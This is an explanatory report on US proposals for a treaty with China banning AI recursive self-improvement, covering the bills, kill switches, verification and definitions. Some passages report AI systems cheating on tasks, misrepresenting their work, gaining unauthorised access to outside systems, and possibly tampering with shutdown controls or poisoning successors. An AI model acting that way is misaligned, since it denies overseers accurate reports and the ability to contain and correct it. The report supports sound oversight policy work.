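# A US–China treaty banning recursive self-improvement of AI: the legislative proposals, verification, kill switches and feasibility

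## What recursive self-improvement is and why a treaty is proposed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In September 2026, members of the US Congress began calling for a treaty between the United States and China that would ban it. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told NBC on 27 September that he wanted a treaty "both enforceable and verifiable", with monitoring of the laboratories that build the most advanced models, as the news agency IANS reported. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked for the same kind of agreement, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026). Sanders introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Khanna has announced a Human Control Over AI Act, which *'Civilizational extinction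 risk'* (Stan, 2026) summarises as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

Both men assume that AI companies are getting close to handing the work of building AI over to AI. How close they are depends on what that work involves.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) starts as a large neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, software adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and code. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is not yet very useful for carrying out tasks. A later stage, reinforcement learning, makes it much more useful. The model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known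 answer or a program that has to pass tests, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

All of this happens on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. A single training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute, the usual measure of the effort, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

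Researchers do many small training runs before the long training run. They change the training recipe or the mix of data, train a small model, see whether the change helped, and extrapolate to full size. These experiments also use compute, as does running the finished model for customers, and the same chips can do any of these jobs.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the human work of developing AI into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. In engineering, Claude can take a loosely specified problem and find its own method, and by the company's count it wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Research means deciding which experiments to run, reading the results and choosing what to try next. Claude can match or beat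 skilled people at carrying out an experiment someone else has specified, but it is still well behind them at choosing goals.

An Anthropic project shows how much AI research AI agents could do without humans in the spring of 2026. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models. Anthropic was also describing its own product. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

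### The loop, and where the idea comes from

Together, these abilities form a loop in which AI systems do research, the research yields a better AI system, and the better system does more and better research. Chan and colleagues describe this as a workforce that grows by its own labour, and they estimate its potential size. OpenAI alone has the chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 5 × 10^5 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which is a human working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate also assumes AI systems that match human experts at today's running costs, and nobody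 has such systems yet.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the core idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to explain how people could keep it under control. Today's advocates of a ban doubt that this condition would be met. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with spreading the term "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps with coining it.

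The same speeches also mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which means AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. Both are levels of ability, whereas RSI is a process. Human researchers might reach either level without RSI, and RSI can start well below either level and stall before reaching it. A treaty banning either ASI or RSI would therefore not ban the other.

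People also disagree about how much of the loop must run without humans to count as RSI. A note by researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use "RSI" for any feedback from AI ability to AI improvement, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. RSI is already under way by the first definition but not by the second. Khanna's usage is closer to the second, since he calls RSI "AI that can train itself" and says that nobody has the capability now.

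### How strong the loop could be

What matters for policy is whether each improvement makes the next one come faster or slower. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A stand for the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, and leaving aside shortages of compute and data,

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ says how much extra research labour helps (less than one might hope, since researchers duplicate each other's work) and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Below 1, progress fades.

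Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. At their average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

This result is striking, but it is based on limited data. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where the loop dies away. The data also come from years in which companies were adding chips very fast, so the estimate may count some hardware gains as software gains. And it applies only after full automation. For the present, when people still do part of the work, Cunningham and colleagues have a separate rough calculation. They measure ability in points on the Epoch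 Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models, and find that the loop can sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

The time each trip round the loop takes also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can approach the vertical only if that time shrinks quickly towards zero. Ord finds this unlikely, because some steps in improving an AI take a minimum amount of time. But he does not think this makes RSI safe. Even without the explosion Good predicted, AI that did the same research ten times faster would give the world a decade of progress every year.

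### The argument for a joint ban

The first argument for a treaty is that as AI takes over AI research, people see less of the work and in time lose the expertise to check it. Chan and colleagues fear that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the making of its successors. Faster research adds to the risk because defences often lag behind threats. AI might speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person, while the virus would spread by itself.

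In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models under test had gained access to outside systems without authorisation. Sanders' office cited these incidents as the reason for his bill, MeriTalk reported. The models were not building successors at the time, so the incidents are evidence about how well laboratories contain their existing agents, but provide little evidence about how strong the self-improvement loop is.

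If Congress banned RSI at home, Chinese laboratories could continue, just as American ones could if Beijing acted alone. Anthropic says a pause by a single laboratory would change who the front-runner is but accomplish much less than a joint pause. The same reasoning applies to a single country, so advocates of a ban want it to cover both countries that lead the field.

Under a joint ban, each side would be tempted to cheat, since whoever continued while the other stopped could take the lead. Each would therefore need to verify for itself that the other had stopped. This is harder than it was with older weapons because, as Anthropic points out, training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many other uses. The company nonetheless says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

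Khanna adds that China has its own reasons to sign. He told NBC that "China doesn't want to lose control over AI models either," and he thinks a more closed society has more to fear from RSI. He may well be right, but this is an American congressman's view of Beijing's interests.

### The argument against

One objection is that the loop is weak or distant. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI is improving AI, but with losses at every step. Agents are good at raising a single score, whereas the best researchers balance many aims at once. Adding more agents has diminishing returns. One person can usefully direct three or four, some people can direct thirty, and hardly anybody could think up three hundred good tasks a day. Companies will also keep arguing over who gets the chips. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

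Lambert relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, the research would go only ten times faster. Ord already counts a tenfold speed-up as dangerous, so Lambert's case depends on the human share staying well above a tenth. A shortage of compute could do more to stop the loop. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

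If the loop is weak, a ban would give up useful research, including any medical advances that faster AI might have brought forward, and would send inspectors into private laboratories to guard against something that is not coming soon. This objection is serious, and the evidence does not yet settle it. The METR researchers who helped produce the 9% figure also say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

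The other opponents accept the danger but reject a treaty because, they argue, slowing down would give the lead to whoever is less careful. VirasoroVirtual reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, doubts the Chinese government would keep its side of a bargain, and that Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against losing the AI race to China. Anthropic acknowledges that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious catch up.

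Supporters of a treaty also start from the fact that a party that stops alone falls behind. They disagree with opponents about whether inspectors could detect cheating in time. If inspectors could, the objection to a treaty would be much weaker. Otherwise, a treaty might be worse than none, because the honest party would comply while the other cheated. Inspectors might also have little time. On the numbers above, a country whose hidden self-improvement loop had reached ten times today's pace would gain a year of progress at today's pace for every five weeks it went undetected.

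The drafters of a ban on recursive self-improvement have to define what it forbids, although AI already does part of the work of improving AI and people do the rest. Enforcing the ban requires finding and counting the chips, then checking what they are used for, since a data centre that serves customers can also run experiments. It also requires a way to stop a system that is out of control and an agreed response if one party breaks the rules. Both governments have to agree to the ban. So far, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks of AI.

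## The proposals in Congress and what each would require

The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the senators present must vote to approve them. Congress cannot make a treaty by passing a bill, but it can direct the government to negotiate, fund the technical groundwork, or ban a technology at home and hope that China follows. Members proposed all three in 2026, but none of their bills has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its present term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

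The proposals differ most in whether a ban comes before or after an agreement with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban American companies first and negotiate afterwards. Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California would start with talks and would not ban anything. Khanna calls for a treaty, but the bill he has announced would also begin with American companies.

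### Khanna's call for a treaty

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, has changed his description of the treaty over time. On 20 September he told CBS that it should ban recursive self-improvement and include safeguards against using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons, according to El Diario NY's *Ro Khanna pide a Trump y Xi un acuerdo* (2026). He wanted international supervision and checks in data centres because, he said, "obviously" nobody could trust the Chinese blindly. In the NBC interview a week later, covered in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he also asked for a working group of American and Chinese technologists to develop common safeguards.

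By December Khanna had five principles: a global pause on RSI, a global pause on AGI, mandatory kill switches, mandatory auditing, and verification that Beijing was complying. EdexLive reported his speech on 4 December. The change from "ban" to "pause" matters for drafting because a pause needs a condition for ending it, and the five principles contain none. Khanna also described AGI as AI that exceeds human capabilities, which most people would call superintelligence. His pause on AGI is therefore close to the ban that Sanders and Casar want.

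Khanna said he had first set out the five principles at the committee Democrats' "previous shadow hearing". A shadow hearing is an unofficial session that members of the minority party sometimes hold because the majority decides when a committee meets. They question invited witnesses much as a committee would, but cannot compel anyone to testify. The earlier session was probably the one on 23 September, which examined whether a binding and verifiable US–China agreement was possible. IANS called that event a "congressional hearing", but its subject fits Khanna's account.

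Khanna also wrote to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, asking them to join American laboratories in slowing development until safeguards caught up. None replied by his deadline of 22 September. In a second round of letters, he asked whether they were building or planned to build self-improving systems, what their timelines were for AGI and superintelligence, whether they were developing kill switches, and how they tested models before release. He also asked whether they would join technical working groups on verification and admit independent inspectors. VirasoroVirtual reported that Khanna accepted they were unlikely to answer in full. Even full answers would only have been the companies' own accounts, but negotiators could have tested a promise to admit inspectors.

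Khanna's letter to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may be more useful. He asked for one formal assessment of how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, and another of how well Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understand the catastrophic risks. He also urged the intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor Chinese frontier laboratories. The United States would need such intelligence under any treaty to check whether China had declared all its laboratories.

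Other Democrats have asked for negotiations without adopting Khanna's list. In a letter before the Trump–Xi summit, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause, as IANS reported in *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The letter does not legally require him to do either.

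Khanna does not expect a comprehensive treaty while Trump is president. In a December speech he named areas where the two countries could act sooner. China would stop its companies from automating cyberattacks, and each government would make its own companies restrict access to advanced AI models for biology. These steps would be simpler than a treaty because each government could impose them at home, but they would not restrict RSI. Khanna still wants to stop AGI, but in the same speech he argued that America must stay ahead of China. A joint pause is compatible with that goal because it would freeze the American lead, but the goal also gives Beijing a reason to refuse a pause.

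### The Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna's own bill would apply inside the United States. CNBC published his summary on 28 September, and *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) sets out the main provisions. The bill would ban self-improving models and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

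Khanna's bill would ban RSI until the rules were in place, after which the agency could license a company to run a self-improving system. A treaty that banned RSI outright would not allow such licenses. If Khanna wants the treaty to follow his bill, the two governments would have to decide whether each could license its own laboratories or whether both had to consent. Leaving the decision to each country would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also let either side exempt its own laboratories from the ban.

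The agency would license the training and deployment of models and regulate the advanced chips that frontier laboratories use. It would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and they would report directly to the agency. It would also set standards for sandboxes (closed test environments), air gaps (physical separation from outside networks) and kill switches. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

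The bill would ask the administration to pursue enforceable agreements with China, along with targeted export controls to deter China and other adversaries from building dangerous AI. These aims conflict to some extent. Export controls slow a rival that has not agreed to anything, but China may want them lifted in exchange for signing. The bill could leave that bargain to the negotiators.

Khanna said he had drawn on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, Palisade Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued for stopping the development of superintelligence. He does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December, and what is publicly known about it still comes from the September summary. The summary is not detailed enough to show what would count as self-improvement under the bill, or how much human direction would exempt a system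 from the ban.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar proposal has gone further through the formal process. Sanders's office announced it as "forthcoming" legislation on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate bill is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

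The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, which The Standard describes as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, was broader. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so, which would also ban AGI. Under the narrower definition, companies could build human-level systems once the pause ended and the regulator approved them.

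The pause covers advanced AI, which the House bill generally defines as a system whose training used at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 11.6 days. An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take the same chips about 116 days. A 100-day run on those chips would fall under the Sanders–Casar bill but not the earlier one.

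During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model), or deploy any they had not already released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, so its length would depend on how fast an administration hired people and wrote rules. A president who disliked the pause could rush through weak rules to end it, while one who disliked the new department could leave posts empty and, perhaps unintentionally, prolong the pause. A treaty partner would also not know when to expect American training to resume.

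Read literally, a ban on modifying covered systems would stop companies from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault. But the sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, so the bill would need an exception for that work.

The bill's effect on RSI is less clear. Khanna told NBC that it would specifically target self-improving AI, but the pause applies to large systems, and much of the research that improves AI uses small ones. An already released model could keep writing code and running experiments on models well below 10^25 operations. When the pause ended, a company could use what it had learned in its next large training run.

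Two other provisions might close this gap. The Standard reports that the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. These provisions could cover many of today's coding agents if officials interpret them broadly, but a narrow interpretation of self-modification might not cover a model that helped build a separate successor.

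After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and obtain its final approval before releasing one to the public. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

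The international clause would require the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors' summary adds coordination with allies and export controls. American companies would have to stop whether or not China had agreed to do the same. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause on those terms. Sanders argues that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their systems more advanced. His argument is strongest if the main danger comes from the leading laboratories, and weaker if a close competitor would continue development after they stopped.

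Several employees of AI companies, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division, have endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* on Boston 25 News. Although Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an enforceable Trump–Xi deal, he praised the sponsors but said the problem needed "a more measured approach".

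Legislators in Britain have also proposed to ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### Talks and measurement before a ban

Liccardo and Kiley's bill would let American AI development continue unrestricted while the US and China worked out what they could verify. According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, it would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding safeguards on model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and compliance checks. The talks would cover loss of human control, AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and major cyber threats. The two governments would also set up a hotline for urgent incidents.

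The bill would remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. It would authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models, to bring experts together on common standards for testing and verification. Congress would receive monthly updates on the negotiations. Liccardo argues that "a lot of technical work must begin now" if political leaders are to negotiate successfully later.

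This approach suits both supporters of a ban and sceptics who want to know whether verification is possible. If China refused to take part, the United States would lose little, since no American laboratory would have stopped work. But talks could go on for years while AI companies automated more of their research, and nothing in the bill would slow them down.

The bill would also forbid participants to share proprietary intellectual property, sensitive security information or anything that would help with distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. These limits are sensible, but they would make the technical work harder. To test an inspection method properly, experts have to try it on real data centres and training runs, whose details are often what a company most wants to keep secret. They might have to start with mock facilities or older models.

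The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would monitor AI self-improvement without banning anything. It would have CAISI track how well AI systems can carry out AI research on their own (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Pre-deployment tests would have to measure a model's ability to do AI research.

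Regulators enforcing a ban would need figures like these to know how much of the loop AI already runs and to notice when that share jumps. But the bill builds on testing agreements between companies and the government, and the authority to request a figure is weaker than the power to demand records and check them. A company's estimate, calculated by its own method, would be poor evidence for accusing that company or a foreign rival of breaking a treaty.

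A draft House spending bill for the 2027 financial year would also require the State Department to report on Chinese AI systems, including their ability to improve "without human intervention", and to compare them with American ones. The South China Morning Post reported that the department would have 180 days after enactment to submit the report.

Two other House bills would build parts of a domestic system that a treaty could later use, though neither would ban RSI. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ended. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, concerns risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

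### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation that would slow the self-improvement loop without stopping it. Companies would have to wait before using a powerful new model to develop a more capable successor. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026). He compared the wait to a control rod slowing the reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would use the time for more safety testing and stay involved in the work.

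Common Dreams reported that the outline also includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. It also reported why Amodei rejects a pause. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he believes authoritarian states must not develop it first. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

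The wait would limit how many rounds the loop could complete each year. Suppose each round consists of building a model, waiting, and then using it to build the next one. If building takes three months, about the length of a large training run, a wait of 60 to 90 days brings each round to five or six months, which allows a little over two rounds a year. If AI cut the building time almost to nothing, the wait alone would still limit the loop to about six rounds a year at 60 days, or four at 90. Anthropic says it will try a wait of 14 days, which would allow about 26 rounds a year if building took almost no time.

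Even a short wait would rule out the near-vertical growth that Ord analysed, as long as companies obeyed it, because the time per round could not shrink towards zero. But progress could still be very fast. If each round doubled the quality of AI software, four rounds in a year would make it 16 times better. Older models could also continue doing research while the newest one was on hold, so the wait would not pause AI-led research.

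Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI similarly told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that Amodei's measures would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Approval might therefore give dangerous work official legitimacy. This objection also applies to the Sanders–Casar and Khanna bills, since both would eventually let a regulator approve advanced models, although the Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence.

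Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. He pointed out that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October that would override certain state AI laws and limit the government's power to block models. Amodei has said that passing as much of the outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The delay is a real setback for the company, but it is voluntary and the company can reverse it.

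A treaty based on a speed limit would restrict each side less than a ban, since both could keep developing AI, but compliance may be harder to check. Inspectors could check a ban on large training runs by looking for the runs themselves. To check compliance with Amodei's rule, they would need to know when a company finished each model, what counted as a new model, and which model had done which piece of research.

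### The draft treaty from MIRI

MIRI published a full draft agreement in November 2025, the only proposal here written as a treaty. It is meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence through a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was a witness at Khanna's December shadow hearing.

The draft would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model. To make those limits enforceable, the parties would track AI chips, gather them into facilities that inspectors can monitor, and check how they are used. The draft would also prohibit research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Other articles would create a technical body to run the system and set rules for inspections, disputes, protective action against violators and withdrawal.

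The bills in Congress leave most of these matters to future negotiators. Sanders and Casar would fix an American compute threshold, and Khanna would put auditors in American laboratories, but neither would give American inspectors the right to enter Chinese data centres. The MIRI draft combines a compute limit with a research ban because a fixed limit would gradually become less effective if researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

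The table compares the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Duration | Enforcement | China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's treaty call | Pause RSI and AGI; require kill switches and audits | No stated end | Verification by a method still to be agreed | Would be a party | Political demand; no treaty text |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban self-improving models; license training and deployment | Until safeguards exist and the agency approves | New federal agency and auditors in laboratories | Asks for enforceable agreements and export controls | Announced; apparently not introduced |
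| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI | Ban permanent; pause until the department has staff and rules | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Directs work towards international bans | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, in committee |
| Liccardo–Kiley bill | Start technical talks, a hotline and work on standards | No ban or pause | State and Commerce departments, reporting to Congress | Seeks binding, verifiable safeguards | Proposed in September |
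| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Measure how far AI carries out AI research | No ban or pause | CAISI, through testing agreements | No provision in the sponsors' outline | Introduced in the House |
| Amodei's outline | Delay the use of new models to build successors | 60 to 90 days per model, extendable | Government regulators and evaluators in companies | No treaty provision in press accounts | Essay; no bill |
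| MIRI draft | Limit training and ban dangerous research | Until development can proceed safely | International technical body and inspections | Would help lead the coalition | Draft by a nonprofit |

### What happens to the bills in January

Sponsors who want to continue after 3 January will have to reintroduce their bills, which will get new numbers and start again in committee. They can change the text then, and the Democrats among them will have a much friendlier Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors of the superintelligence ban, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

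If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when every member votes. On those figures, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there even without a veto. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, which both Khanna's bill and the Sanders–Casar bill would in effect require.

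Democrats have not agreed on how to handle AI legislation either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated a leadership challenger who had backed a joint committee on AI, and he has not said whether he supports one. Several committees could claim jurisdiction over a bill that creates a new department, regulates chips and directs negotiations with China.

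The bills most likely to attract Republican votes are those that already have Republican sponsors, such as the monitoring and kill-switch bills. They could give the United States better information and some emergency powers before any treaty exists. Neither would commit the country to stopping RSI. For a treaty to do that, a president would have to choose to negotiate it, and it would then need 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators voted.

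## Defining what is banned

"Self-improving AI" has no agreed definition, though the politicians calling for a ban talk as if it did. A treaty needs one that American and Chinese inspectors would apply in the same way, in laboratories where people and AI already share the work. Drafters could define the banned activity by the absence of people, by a system's changes to itself, by what the finished system can do, by the compute used to train it, or by how fast AI-led research is moving. Some of these definitions would allow what the leading American laboratories are doing, while others would mean they were already in breach in September 2026.

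### What two laboratories reported

Anthropic and OpenAI are a good test case because both have publicly described how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported in September that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set OpenAI's research priorities.

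Anthropic also has its own threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

All of this came from the companies, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Anthropic also had reasons to overstate or understate its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but it had also promised to have stronger security in place by the time it crossed the threshold. A detailed outside check came only in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence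 METR found most informative.

### An AI that works alone

Khanna told NBC that RSI is "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings", IANS reported. Amodei similarly defines it as a process in which AI, without human involvement, repeatedly improves its own code, design and training and goes on to develop its successors, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

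Neither laboratory met this definition in September, because people supervised the work Claude led and people directed OpenAI's intern. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that even in October, AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

An inspector would have to use logs and interviews to establish who chose the experiments, who interpreted the results and who started the final training run. A laboratory could appear to comply by keeping a person in the decision process. If AI agents proposed 1,000 experiments a day and one employee approved them all in an eight-hour shift, the employee would have less than 30 seconds to review each one.

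Western and Chinese scientists proposed a somewhat stronger rule in March 2024, in a statement from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed it. They wanted no AI system to be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". Assistance is the stricter condition because it requires people to do some of the work, while approval may take only a signature. The statement has no legal force, but it gives negotiators a wording that senior scientists from both countries have already accepted.

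Katten's *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), a law firm's guide to overseeing AI, suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Inspectors could check these documents. They could also test whether approvers were making real decisions by asking them to explain a sample and by looking at how often they had refused, since never refusing would be a bad sign.

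Even with good paperwork, a company would not break this rule until it had automated almost all of the work. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory where people did 1% of the work could move up to 100 times faster and still comply. The definition therefore suits people who think the danger begins when humans are no longer involved, but it does little for those who think AI progress is already too fast.

### A system that changes itself

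Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would also ban certain acts by the system. In Stan's account, the ban would cover a model that either improved itself *or* tampered with its own goals and controls. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes a ban on AI that can improve itself *and* modify its objectives without human input. Both outlets were paraphrasing CNBC, so the text of the bill may resolve the difference. If the bill uses "and", a company could let a system improve its own abilities freely as long as its objectives stayed the same.

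"Itself" is also ambiguous. When Claude writes code to train the next Claude, its own parameters stay the same and the training produces a second set. A ban on self-modification would not cover this unless it also included successors, as the Beijing wording does. Neither company has reported that its research systems changed their own objectives or controls, so on the published figures both would comply.

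A model's objectives would be very hard to inspect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, explains that a model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, which nobody can adjust by hand to give the model a particular goal. Any further training might change what the model tends to pursue, even if the training had another purpose. Because there is no list of objectives to check, an inspector could at best compare the model's behaviour before and after training.

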